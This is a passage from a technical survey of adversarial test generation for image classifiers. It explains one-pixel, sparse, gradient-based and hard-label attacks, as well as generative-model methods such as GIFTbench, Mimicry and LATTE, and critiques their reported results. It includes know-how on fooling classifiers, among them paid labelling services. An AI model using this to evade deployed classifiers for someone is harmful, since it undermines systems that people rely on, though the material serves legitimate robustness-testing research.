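The Transformers in the study have fewer than 400,000 weights, and the one-layer model treats each pixel as a separate position with only three numbers. PyCT worked on larger convolutional networks, flipping the predictions for 85 images on ResNet18 and 75 on VGG16, so the number of weights isn't the only limit. Attention compares every position with every other, and each row of scores adds branches. It is an open question whether solving along these branches remains practical for a Transformer of ordinary size. For text, PyCT would first need a way to restrict the solver to real words.

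## Searching over pixels

Search can work with the classifier's outputs alone, whereas verifiers and concolic testers need its weights or code. The size of the network then affects only how long each query takes.

### The margin score

Most score-based methods try to lower the margin, which is the model's score for the expected class minus its highest score for any other class:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x)

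Here y is the seed's label and f_j(x) is the score of class j. The margin is positive when the classifier predicts y and negative when another class has a higher score. In the small network, s is the margin of class A.

Some methods lower only the confidence in the expected class, which is simpler but can favor the wrong candidate. Suppose one candidate image gets confidences of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, with the expected class first, and another gets 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11. The first has the lower confidence in the expected class, but the second is closer to being misclassified, with a margin of 0.01 instead of 0.10.

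Hard-label access reveals only the sign of the margin, so methods for this case first find any image with a wrong label, however distorted, and then move it closer to the seed. They minimize the distance to the seed instead of a score, and they succeed once that distance is within the perturbation budget.

### Differential evolution and the one-pixel attack

How little has to change for a flip? Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, allowed a single pixel to take any colour and used differential evolution to find it. The method needs the seed and the classifier's confidences, and works as follows:

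1. Create 400 candidates, each consisting of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values.
2. For each candidate, create a child by picking three random candidates a, b and c and computing a + F·(b − c), with F = 0.5.
3. Run the classifier on the child's image. The child replaces its parent, the candidate with the same number in the list, only if it scores better.
4. Repeat for up to 100 generations, or stop early once the confidence passes a threshold.

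For example:

| | x | y | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 20 | 200 | 50 | 30 |
| b | 12 | 8 | 100 | 150 | 90 |
| c | 6 | 12 | 140 | 70 | 50 |
| Child | 13 | 18 | 180 | 90 | 50 |

(The formula in the paper adds b and c instead of subtracting them. This is presumably a misprint, since here it would give a red value of 320, when the maximum is 255.)

The difference b − c sets the step size. At first the candidates are scattered over the image, so the steps are large. Once they have gathered around one pixel, the steps become tiny, which helps fine-tune its colour. But if no colour at that pixel changes the label, the search is stuck and has to restart, which may have happened to the baseline that Hong and colleagues compared with PyCT.

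On CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues ran a separate search for each of the nine wrong classes, raising the classifier's confidence in that class until it passed 50%. They counted an image as a success if any of the nine searches worked. On ImageNet, they lowered the confidence in the true class instead, stopping once it fell below 5%. A full run takes about 40,000 queries, but the average run used 12,400 to 20,000 on three CIFAR-10 networks and 25,600 on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier.

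| Images and method | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy CIFAR-10 images, differential evolution | 68.7% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Noisy CIFAR-10 images, random pixels | 49.7% | 41.7% | 15.6% |
| Original CIFAR-10 images, differential evolution | 22.6% | 35.2% | 31.4% |

The high figures in the first row come from a version of CIFAR-10 whose makers had blurred, rotated or otherwise altered many of the images, and they include images that the networks already misclassified. On original images that the networks classified correctly, changing one pixel changed the predicted class for about a quarter to a third. A follow-up, *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), used the same search settings and also counted only correctly classified images. On AlexNet, changing one pixel changed the predicted class for about 16% of 150 images.

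It is hard to tell how much differential evolution contributed. Su and colleagues write that the random baseline tried 100 changes per image, but also that both methods had 80,000 evaluations. If the baseline had only 100 tries, its 49.7% is impressive and the comparison is unfair. A simpler method would be to try only extreme colours at every pixel. Setting each colour channel to its minimum or maximum gives eight colours, so covering all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries. That is fewer than differential evolution needed on average, although this method would miss flips that require an intermediate colour.

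GenAttack uses a genetic algorithm, a close relative of differential evolution. Genetic algorithms typically create a child by taking some values from one parent and the rest from another, a step called crossover, and then changing a few values at random. Su and colleagues left out crossover. Crossover is more useful when a candidate describes changes to the whole image, because a child can combine one parent's helpful change in one region with the other parent's helpful change elsewhere. Every child still requires a query, and crossover produces little new once the candidates are nearly identical.

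### Random changes, kept only if they help

Random search keeps one candidate image instead of a population. At each step, Square Attack changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change only if the score improves. Sparse-RS extends this idea to a fixed number of separate pixels. At each step it resets some of the changed pixels, picks the same number of new ones at random, and gives each a random extreme colour. It swaps many pixels at first and fewer later. Both methods use one query per step.

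Keeping only the improvements makes an enormous difference, as a simple model in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) illustrates. Suppose that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels would help if changed, and that the label flips once 10 of these are among the 20 changed pixels. If j helpful pixels are already in the set, swapping one pixel helps only if it removes an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one, which has probability

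(20 − j)/20 · (50 − j)/1,004.

The search therefore takes about 20 steps on average to find the first helpful pixel, about 45 to get from the ninth to the tenth, and about 300 to find all ten. If the search accepted every swap, at most about one in 70 million sets would contain enough helpful pixels.

Under this model, random search can stall on large images. If a 224-by-224-pixel image still has only 50 helpful pixels, the expected number of steps rises from 300 to about 15,000, because most swaps pick a useless pixel. Changing larger shapes can reduce the number of choices. *STROKE* (2026) covers parts of the image with a few rotated rectangles, adding them one at a time and refining them. Generators that search over latent vectors don't choose pixels at all.

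### Moving blocks of pixels to the edge of the budget

*DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) uses a score-based method for L∞ budgets. If the margin were linear in the pixel values, its lowest point within the budget would have every value at its upper or lower limit. One query per value would then be enough to find the better limit. Since real margins aren't linear, DeepSearch repeats the procedure from the point it has reached.

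On the small network, suppose the budget is 0.09 around the seed (0.6, 0.3), where s is 0.2. Raising x1 alone to 0.69 increases s to 0.29, and raising x2 alone to 0.39 lowers it to 0.11. DeepSearch therefore combines the lower limit for x1 with the upper limit for x2. At the resulting point, (0.51, 0.39), s is 0.02 and the class is still A. The second round reverses the choice for x1. Raising it to 0.69 turns on h2 and lowers s to −0.04, which flips the label.

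A large image has too many values for this, so DeepSearch changes blocks of neighbouring pixels together. It starts with blocks of 32 by 32 pixels on ImageNet and 4 by 4 on smaller images. If a round produces no flip, it divides each block into four and continues. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset, with a budget of 8/255. The limit was 10,000 queries on ImageNet and 20,000 on the other datasets.

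| Dataset and training | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), normal | 100% | 229 |
| SVHN, adversarial | 83.1% | 1,808 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 100% | 247 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 47.7% | 963 |
| ImageNet, normal | 99.3% | 561 |

In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial inputs while training the network and teach it to classify them correctly. For networks trained this way, Zhang and colleagues lowered the score of the expected class instead of the margin because that worked better.

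On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, blocks reduced the queries DeepSearch needed per success from 2,292 to 963 but did not change its success rate. The best competing method had almost the same success rate, 47.4%. Most of the remaining images may have no flip within the budget, though only a verifier could prove that. If so, no search could do much better.

### Projected gradient descent and masked gradients

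White-box methods don't need to try each pixel, because a single gradient calculation estimates the effect of all of them. The usual yardstick is projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers the margin, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. With only one step as large as the budget ε, it becomes the fast gradient sign method:

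x′ = x − ε·sign(∇m(x))

At the small network's seed, the gradient is (1, −1), so PGD lowers x1 and raises x2. With a budget of 0.09, it ends up at (0.51, 0.39) and stays there, because h2 is off along the whole path and the gradient doesn't change. At a random starting point such as (0.67, 0.37), where h2 is on, the gradient is (−2, −4), so PGD raises both inputs and finds the flip at (0.69, 0.39). This is why testers run PGD from several random starting points.

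PGD fails if the gradient contains no useful information. Suppose a developer multiplies s by 10,000 and converts it into a confidence with a sigmoid function. No label changes, but the confidence at the seed is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1 and its gradient to 0. A PGD attack on this confidence has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust even though there is still a flip at a distance of 0.083. Researchers call this gradient masking. A search guided by the confidences would also get stuck, because the confidence is constant near the seed, but a hard-label method would be unaffected because the labels are the same. With white-box access, a tester can avoid the problem here by running PGD on s instead.

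A large gradient can also be misleading, especially under an L0 budget. It describes the effect of tiny changes, but a one-pixel test may turn a black pixel white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the predicted effect of changing a pixel with the actual effect on the margin. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 classifiers, and it was negative on two others whose training included a sparse version of PGD.

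### Sparse-pixel attacks in 2026

The same paper introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which uses the gradient only to choose candidate changes. At each step, GRS picks new pixels at random but favours those with a large predicted effect. It sets each to the extreme colour indicated by the gradient, and drops pixels that seem to contribute little. It then runs the classifier and keeps the change only if the margin improves. Until it finds an improvement, it avoids pixels it has just tried, since the unchanged gradient would keep leading it back to them.

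The table below gives robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the classifier labels correctly both before and after the attack. Lower values mean a stronger attack. Each method had 10,000 steps, and the sparse PGD figures are the better result from two versions.

| Classifier | Pixels | Sparse PGD | Sparse-RS | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
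| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ changes (WideResNet) | 20 | 8.7% | 5.8% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse PGD (sAT) | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse PGD (sTRADES) | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, normal training (ResNet-50) | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, trained against L∞ changes (XCiT transformer) | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 26.4% |

The sAT row shows that a misleading gradient can badly distort a robustness test. Under sparse PGD, the classifier seems to withstand 20 changed pixels on 75% of the images, but Sparse-RS, which doesn't use gradients, lowers this to 35%. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-100. With ten changed pixels, sAT's robust accuracy was 56.8% against the stronger version of sparse PGD and 41.6% against Sparse-RS. The gap isn't always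 large. A model trained with the paper's own faster method had robust accuracies of 54.4% and 54.3% against the same two attacks.

On the XCiT transformer, the gradient is helpful and Sparse-RS wastes many queries on useless pixels. GRS does well in both situations. Its most important component is its rule of keeping only improvements. Without this rule, the attack was weaker, and robust accuracy on five CIFAR-10 settings was 11.5 to 29.2 points higher.

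The comparison favours GRS somewhat, because each of its steps needs a gradient and takes about as much computing time as three queries. With equal computing time, Sparse-RS could have made 30,000 queries instead of 10,000. GRS also requires white-box access, so Sparse-RS remains the strongest method in the table for testers who see only the scores. sparse-AutoAttack, which combines Sparse-RS with both versions of sparse PGD, was significantly stronger than GRS on one of the 13 CIFAR-10 settings and weaker on seven.

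### Walking along the boundary

Boundary Attack, the hard-label method of Brendel and colleagues, needs a seed and an image that the classifier already labels differently. Each step moves this image a little in a random sideways direction and then a little towards the seed. The attack keeps the new image only if the label is still wrong. The image gradually approaches the seed along the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. The method is slow because it makes almost no use of earlier queries.

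HopSkipJump queries the classifier to estimate the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. From a point on the boundary, it tries many small random changes, adds the directions of those that keep the wrong label, and subtracts the rest. It then moves the image in the resulting direction and uses binary search to return to the boundary, closer to the seed. Most of its queries go into the estimate, and a few hundred random directions give only a rough one for an image with hundreds of thousands of values.

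*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured the progress of such methods on 1,000 ImageNet images and the classifier Inception-v4. The mean L2 distance between HopSkipJump's images and their seeds was 44.5 after 2,000 queries and 11.7 after 10,000. The study's limit for success at this image size is a distance of about 16.4, or a typical change of 0.032 per value.

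### Measuring distance along a ray

Instead of following the boundary, a generator can choose a direction d from the seed x and measure how far it has to go before the label flips:

g(d) = the smallest r > 0 for which x + r·d has a different label

It then looks for the direction with the smallest g. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this turns a yes-or-no answer into a continuous quantity, but that each value requires a binary search and therefore many queries.

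On the small network, the direction (1, 1) raises both inputs equally. If the label is known to have flipped at r = 0.3 in this direction, the generator tries 0.15 (B), 0.075 (A), 0.1125 (B), 0.09375 (B) and 0.084375 (B). These five queries place the boundary between 0.075 and 0.084375. The exact value is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Checking whether another direction is better can take a single query. The direction (−1, 1) lowers x1 and raises x2. At r = 0.084375 the class is still A, so the generator can discard this direction without measuring its exact distance of 0.1. (This assumes that the label flips only once along the ray.)

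ARS-OPT, the method of Xu and colleagues, estimates how g changes with the direction and adds momentum, so that earlier steps influence the next one. A variant, PARS-OPT, also uses surrogate models, which are other classifiers whose gradients the tester can compute. It uses these gradients to find promising directions, since different classifiers often have similar weaknesses. On Inception-v4, PARS-OPT with two surrogates reduced the mean distance to 9.9 after 2,000 queries and 3.1 after 10,000. On CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, it succeeded on 78.8% of the images within 10,000 queries, compared with 30.7% for ARS-OPT.

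Surrogates don't always help. When the goal was a particular wrong class on Swin Transformer, another ImageNet classifier, a version of ARS-OPT that searched fewer dimensions reached a mean distance of 3.8 after 20,000 queries, but adding two surrogates increased it to 4.8. A search for a particular wrong class needs an image of that class to start from, and *GuidedRay* (2026) allows several such images so that it can choose among starting directions.

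### Hard-label attacks that search over signs

Under an L∞ budget, RayS searches only directions in which each value is +1 or −1. It starts with +1 everywhere, reverses the signs in one half of the image and then the other, and continues with smaller and smaller parts. It keeps only the reversals that shorten the distance to the decision boundary. ADBA follows the same scheme but saves queries by comparing two reversals at the current best distance.

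*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves the starting point. Its method, DPAttack, uses the frequencies in the image to build a blocky pattern of plus and minus signs without querying the classifier. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, the label flipped at an average L∞ distance of 0.078 along these patterns, compared with 0.354 along ADBA's starting direction. DPAttack then reverses whole runs of equal signs instead of cutting the image into equal parts. The table gives success rates for the same classifier on 200 ImageNet images with a budget of 0.05.

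| Query limit | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DPAttack's advantage is largest when few queries are allowed. With 5,000 queries, RayS, from 2020, does just as well. A developer testing a model on their own computer can easily run 5,000 queries per image, so DPAttack is more useful for testing paid services. On four commercial image-labelling services, it succeeded on 75% to 100% of the images with the same query budget, using about 20 queries per success.

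HopSkipJump hardly improves after the first 1,000 queries. Liu and colleagues think such results occur because gradients are hard to estimate in so many dimensions, particularly under an L∞ budget.

Adversarial training remains a much bigger obstacle. Within 1,000 queries, DPAttack changed an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier's label for 48.5% of the images, compared with 44.5% for RayS. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the rates were 21.0% and 20.5%, a difference of one image out of 200.

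## Searching through generative models and structured image descriptions

Pixel budgets make it reasonable to reuse the seed's label, but they also rule out many harmless changes. If a handwritten 7 moves one pixel to the right, pixels along its edges switch between black and white. The L∞ distance is then close to 1, far above any usual budget, although everyone still sees a 7. Slanting the digit or drawing it with a thicker pen has the same effect, and all these changes are common in the inputs that classifiers receive in use.

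Letting the search make larger pixel changes mostly adds noise. Testers therefore describe the image in another form, change that description, and turn it back into pixels. The description can be a drawing made of curves or a latent vector, which is the list of numbers from which a generative model produces an image. Small changes to either can alter shape, pose or style. The search works much as it does over pixels, but the tester can no longer rely on a small pixel distance as evidence that the label still holds.

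### DeepJanus: digits as drawings

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, treated handwritten digits as drawings. Their tool, DeepJanus, converts an MNIST digit into Bézier curves. A typical curve has a start point P0, an end point P3, and two control points, P1 and P2, that pull the line towards them:

B(t) = (1 − t)³·P0 + 3(1 − t)²·t·P1 + 3(1 − t)·t²·P2 + t³·P3, with t running from 0 to 1.

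Moving P1 by 2 units shifts the middle of the curve (t = 0.5) by 0.75 units, and the curve stays smooth. DeepJanus moves one randomly chosen point at a time and then redraws the digit at 28 by 28 pixels.

The tool looks for pairs of similar digits on either side of the decision boundary, one that the classifier gets right and one that it gets wrong. Each pair starts as two copies of a correctly classified seed, one of them slightly changed. Two scores guide the search:

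- **Closeness to the boundary** is the product of the two images' margin scores. Margins of 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.18, and lower is better. Once one margin turns negative, the pair lies across the boundary and the score becomes −1, however far across the second image is. DeepJanus therefore gains nothing by distorting it further.
- **Quality** is higher if the two images resemble each other and the pair differs from those already found.

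DeepJanus stores a successful pair if it differs enough from its nearest neighbour in the collection. Otherwise, it keeps whichever of the two pairs has the more similar images. This prevents the collection from filling up with versions of the same failure.

Riccio and Tonella had people judge the results for two versions of the same network, one 99.1% accurate and the other, deliberately trained badly, 84.3%. From each they took 90 misclassified images. People recognised the seed's digit in 69 of the images for the accurate classifier and 82 of those for the weak one. Even when they recognised the digit, they were much less sure about the accurate classifier's images, with an average confidence of 0.46 against 1.52 on a scale from −2 to 2. The better the classifier, the more its nearest mistakes lie where people hesitate too, which makes label preservation harder to achieve. (Only one person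 judged each image, and the form had no option for "not a digit", so some of the 69 may be lucky guesses.)

DeepJanus only works if someone supplies a drawing format for the images. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, could run it on digits, clothing and house numbers, but not on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, because nobody has a comparable format for photographs.

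### Sinvad: a description learned from data

In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) used an image description that a neural network learns by itself. Their tool, Sinvad, uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder compresses an image into a latent vector and a decoder reconstructs the image from it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the latent vectors close to a standard normal distribution, so vectors between those of known images usually decode into plausible images too.

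Sinvad encodes a seed and adds random noise to its latent vector to create a population. It then mixes and mutates the vectors and keeps those whose images bring the classifier closer to a mistake. If progress stalls, it makes smaller changes. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Weißl and colleagues found that the changes shrank until the search ended early, and the resulting images looked blurred rather than different in content.

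### The genetic algorithm in GIFTbench

Sinvad combines one search method with one generative model, so its results don't reveal which of the two matters more. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, by Maryam and three colleagues, ran the same genetic algorithm on three kinds of model. Later papers call this benchmark GIFTbench. Besides VAEs, it covers:

- **Generative adversarial networks (GANs)**, in which a generator turns random vectors into images while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. The generators here also receive the class they should draw.
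- **Diffusion models**, which learn to remove noise from images step by step and can therefore turn pure noise into an image. GIFTbench uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, adapted to each task, with a text prompt that names the class.

The algorithm takes the following steps:

1. Choose a seed. For a VAE, this is the latent vector of a labelled test image. For the other models, it is a random vector together with a requested class. Discard the seed if the classifier doesn't assign the expected class to its image.
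2. Create 25 variants of the seed by adding δ·ε, where ε is a list of normally distributed random numbers and δ is the step size.
3. Generate the 25 images and compute their margins. If the lowest margin is negative, return that image and stop.
4. Otherwise keep the ten best vectors. Double δ if the lowest margin hasn't changed since the previous round, and reset it to its starting value if it has.
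5. Create 15 children. Each takes the first part of its vector from one of the ten and the rest from another, with a random cutting point, and then receives noise as in step 2.
6. Clamp the children, which means moving any number outside the range seen in training to the nearest limit. Return to step 3, for at most 250 rounds.

Suppose the parents are (0.4, −1.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, −1.0, 0.9, −0.3) and the cut is in the middle. The child is (0.4, −1.2, 0.9, −0.3). Multiplying the random numbers 1, −2, 0.2 and 0 by δ = 0.5 and adding the results to the child gives (0.9, −2.2, 1.0, −0.3). If the limits are −2 and 2, clamping changes −2.2 to −2.

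Doubling the step when the search stalls is the opposite of what Sinvad does. Ten stalled rounds in a row multiply the step by 1,024, but even a tiny improvement resets it to its starting value, which may be why that value mattered so much. The study compared starting steps of 1/10,000 and 1/1,000 of the range of latent values. On MNIST with a GAN, the smaller starting step flipped 8 of 99 labels within 250 rounds, and the larger one flipped 96.

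In preliminary experiments, clamping was essential for producing recognisable images. But it limits each number separately, so it can't exclude a combination of ordinary values that never occurred together in training.

Latent vectors are useful because the generative model turns most of them into something resembling an image of the right kind. People often attribute their appeal to their small size, but the diffusion model's latent vector has 16,384 numbers, 21 times as many as an MNIST image has pixels.

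### From 100 seeds to 12 usable tests

The study covered five tasks: MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, CIFAR-10, and two ImageNet classes, teddy bears and pizzas. Each model started with 100 seeds per task. In total, 364 people judged the images whose labels had flipped. Two of them looked at each image and either chose a class or answered that the image didn't belong to the task. The study didn't count an image as valid if the two disagreed.

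The table follows the diffusion model's seeds at the larger starting step. The last two columns give the final count for the other models.

| Task | Seeds classified as expected | Flips | Agreed to be valid | Label kept | Label kept, GAN | Label kept, VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 | 87 | 35 | 12 | 42 | 36 |
| SVHN | 95 | 95 | 22 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 87 | 54 | 37 | 5 | 4 |
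| ImageNet, teddy bear | 87 | 87 | 82 | 46 | 23 | 9 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 73 | 73 | 73 | 63 | 44 | 15 |

Every combination of model and task flipped the label for at least 97% of its seeds, so the flip rate no longer separates good generators from bad ones. The number of usable tests varies more, from 4 to 63. On MNIST, the diffusion model flipped all 87 labels, but only 35 of the images were valid, and in 23 of those people did not see the original digit. The classifier may have been right about many of those 23.

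The two assessors either rejected or disagreed about the other 52 MNIST images, and the published table doesn't separate these cases. The validity rate of 40% is 35 out of 87, so a disagreement lowers it as much as a rejection does. This rule is strict but sensible for a tester who wants clear failures.

The best model depends on the images. Stable Diffusion was trained on colour pictures and does poorly on small grey digits, while the VAE does poorly on photographs. Only 14 of the VAE's 100 teddy bear seeds passed the first check, because the classifier mislabelled the others after reconstruction. The effect of the step size is less clear. With the diffusion model, the larger step raised the number of usable tests from 6 to 12 on MNIST but cut it from 15 to 4 on SVHN.

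Diffusion models are also slow. Producing a CIFAR-10 image took the diffusion model 1.9 seconds and the GAN 1.7 milliseconds. At the average number of rounds, a flip takes about 11 minutes with the diffusion model and one second with the GAN, if each generates its images one at a time. Since many flips are useless, a usable test takes about 26 minutes of generation with the diffusion model and 15 seconds with the GAN. But people have to look at 14 flipped images from the GAN to find a usable one, and only two or three from the diffusion model. If people's time matters more than computing time, the diffusion model can still be the better choice.

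When a GAN or diffusion model generates the starting image, the image's label can be wrong because no person has checked it. The tester requests a 7, and the only check is that the classifier under test also labels the image a 7. If the generator drew something closer to a 1, the final image fails the human check even if the search hardly changed it. People saw only images whose predicted label the search had changed, so the results don't show how many starting labels were wrong. The classifier check also excludes the 13 MNIST seeds that the classifier didn't label as requested, some of which it may have misclassified.

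### Mimicry: mixing two classes layer by layer

GIFTbench adds noise to the whole latent vector, with no control over what changes in the image. Mimicry, a tool by Weißl and colleagues, uses StyleGAN, a type of GAN that offers more control. StyleGAN first converts its random vector and the requested class into a series of style vectors, one per layer of the generator. In StyleGAN2, the first three vectors mainly control shape and perspective, the next four textures and finer structure, and the last ones colour.

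Mimicry generates an image of the starting class, checks that the classifier agrees, and looks up which class comes second in the classifier's scores. It then samples the style vectors of an image from that second class and mixes the two sets:

w′ᵢ = κᵢ·wᵢ + (1 − κᵢ)·vᵢ,

where wᵢ and vᵢ are the style vectors of the first and second image at layer i. An evolutionary algorithm searches for the weights κᵢ. To turn a blue car into a white one, for example, it could keep κ near 1 in the early layers and lower it in the last, so that only the colour comes from an image of a white truck.

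The main score is |p1 − p2| / (p1 + p2), where p1 and p2 are the confidences in the two classes. Confidences of 0.90 and 0.05 give 0.89, while 0.48 and 0.46 give 0.02. Lower scores are better and an exact tie gives 0, so Mimicry searches for images on the decision boundary. Some of these images keep their predicted class, so a tester who needs label flips has to select the ones that don't.

About 20 people per dataset judged validity in this study. They looked at ten images from each tool and could select several classes for an image. The table gives the percentage of judgements in which they recognised any class of the task ("valid") and the percentage in which they recognised the starting class ("label kept").

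| Dataset | Mimicry, valid | Mimicry, label kept | Sinvad, valid | Sinvad, label kept | DeepJanus, valid | DeepJanus, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5 | 46.0 | 79.0 | 36.0 | 83.0 | 69.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 94.4 | 41.7 | 75.7 | 27.2 | 81.6 | 26.6 |
| SVHN | 86.5 | 24.0 | 67.3 | 13.4 | 79.0 | 32.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 25.5 | – | – |
| ImageNet (10 classes) | 71.1 | 18.8 | 70.7 | 24.3 | – | – |

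On every dataset, Mimicry's images are the most likely to be valid. Weißl and colleagues also say that Mimicry generally preserves labels better than the other tools, but DeepJanus did better on both digit datasets where they compared the two. On MNIST, people recognised the second class in 42% of the judgements of Mimicry's images, almost as often as the first. This is to be expected, because Mimicry mixes two classes until the image is near the classifier's boundary between them. Such images are useful for studying where a classifier's boundaries lie, but many are poor evidence that it made a mistake.

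With only ten images per tool and dataset, a few unusual images can change these percentages considerably.

### Truncation: moving towards the average image

A StyleGAN image tends to look strange when its style vectors are far from the average. Truncation pulls them back:

w′ = w̄ + ψ·(w − w̄)

Here w̄ is the average style vector and ψ lies between 0 and 1. If one coordinate averages 0.2 and an image has the value 1.2, a ψ of 0.6 changes the image's value to 0.8. Lower values of ψ make images more typical but also more alike.

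Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) tried two searches in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*. Style mixing truncates the image, mixes it with a rival class as Mimicry does, and uses binary search to find the smallest share of the rival that flips the label. First-flip lowers ψ in steps, without mixing, until the predicted class changes. For each setting, they collected 25 flipped images that had passed automatic screening by classifier confidence and image similarity. Two people who didn't know the settings then judged whether each image was a valid example of its original class, settling disagreements by discussion, so "valid" in this study includes label preservation.

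| Search | Truncation | MNIST, seeds sampled | MNIST, accepted of 25 | CIFAR-10, seeds sampled | CIFAR-10, accepted of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style mixing | none | 504 | 11 | 275 | 13 |
| Style mixing | ψ = 0.8 | 461 | 16 | 252 | 16 |
| Style mixing | ψ = 0.6 | 455 | 20 | 158 | 17 |
| Style mixing | ψ = 0.5 | 448 | 17 | 118 | 16 |
| Style mixing | adaptive | 161 | 15 | 255 | 13 |
| First-flip | lowered in steps | 499 | 19 | 266 | 16 |

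Moderate truncation seems to help on MNIST, where people accepted 20 images instead of 11. The best setting is uncertain, since 0.6 beat 0.5 by only three images. With truncation, the accepted images were also more alike. Truncation had little room to help on FashionMNIST, where people accepted 23 of 25 images without it.

The adaptive version lowers ψ for each seed only as far as needed for its starting image to pass the screening, so it can use seeds that the other settings discard. It needed about a third as many seeds on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it was hardly better than no truncation. First-flip was most efficient on FashionMNIST, where 93 seeds were enough for 25 accepted images. Surprisingly, the image becomes more typical while the classifier starts to misclassify it. In one MNIST example, a shape that people had rejected became a recognisable digit at ψ = 0.55, and the classifier's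 prediction changed only then.

### LATTE: one short step towards another class

Mimicry refines each image over thousands of queries. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) introduces LATTE, which takes one step per image and doesn't use the classifier's outputs while generating. It encodes a seed and an "anchor", a randomly chosen image from another class, and moves the seed's latent code 30% of the way towards the anchor's.

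LATTE's model is a VQ-VAE, a variant of the VAE with a fixed codebook of latent vectors, 512 in this case. After the step, LATTE replaces each part of the code with the nearest codebook entry and decodes the result. For example, if one entry is (0, 0), another is (1, 1), and the step leads to (0.3, 0.4), the decoder receives (0, 0). This keeps the decoder's input similar to its training input. The method needs only hard-label access because it uses the classifier only to label the finished images.

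With 10,000 anchors per seed, LATTE found a flip for all 100 seeds on each of the six classifiers in the comparison. Mimicry found one for 98 or 99% of the seeds and Sinvad for 29 to 44%. LATTE also found the most flips in total. On the MNIST classifier LeNet-4, it found 2,982, compared with 2,451 for Mimicry and 322 for Sinvad. These totals are hard to interpret because the paper gives the budget both as 10,000 tests for each of 100 seeds and as 10,000 altogether, so 2,982 flips could mean a rate of 0.3% or 30%. The counts also differ between experiments. For LeNet-5, a similar classifier, the count is 2,875 in the main comparison and over 4,300 in a later experiment with the same step length.

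Duan and colleagues used DINOv2, a neural network that converts images into vectors reflecting their content, to measure how far each test had moved from its seed. The average cosine distance on MNIST was 0.112 for LATTE, 0.135 for Sinvad and 0.159 for Mimicry, and the order was the same on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This suggests that LATTE's images stay closer to their seeds, but not that they keep their labels, since every step leads towards another class and no people judged the images.

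It would also help to know how many labels change when LATTE encodes and decodes a seed without taking a step, since poor reconstruction alone can cause a misclassification. GIFTbench controls for this by first testing the classifier on the reconstructed seed.

### HyNeA: adjusting a diffusion model for each test

Searching with a diffusion model is slow because each candidate image takes so long to produce. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, by Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), replaces the search with gradients. Its tool, HyNeA, keeps the diffusion model's own weights fixed and attaches a trainable copy of some of its layers. The connections between the two start at zero, so the first image is exactly what the original model would have produced. HyNeA then adjusts the copy to reduce

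distance(X, X₀) − log p_t(X),

where X₀ is the first image, X is the current one and p_t(X) is the classifier's confidence in a chosen wrong class. The distance is measured in pixels. The second term falls from 4.6 to 0.7 as that confidence rises from 1% to 50%. Computing the gradient means working backwards through the classifier and every denoising step, so HyNeA needs white-box access. After each adjustment it generates the image again, and it stops once the label flips. The next test starts with a fresh copy.

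On ImageNet, HyNeA flipped the label in every attempt on three classifiers. On one of them, a WideResNet, it needed 25 queries per test on average, compared with about 700 for GIFTbench and 2,500 for Mimicry. The difference in time was much smaller, with HyNeA taking 94 seconds, GIFTbench 206 and Mimicry 109, because each of HyNeA's gradient calculations takes a long time. Mimicry flipped 82 to 95% of the labels, but it was run with HyNeA's objective instead of its own and with at most 2,700 queries instead of the 15,000 in its original evaluation.

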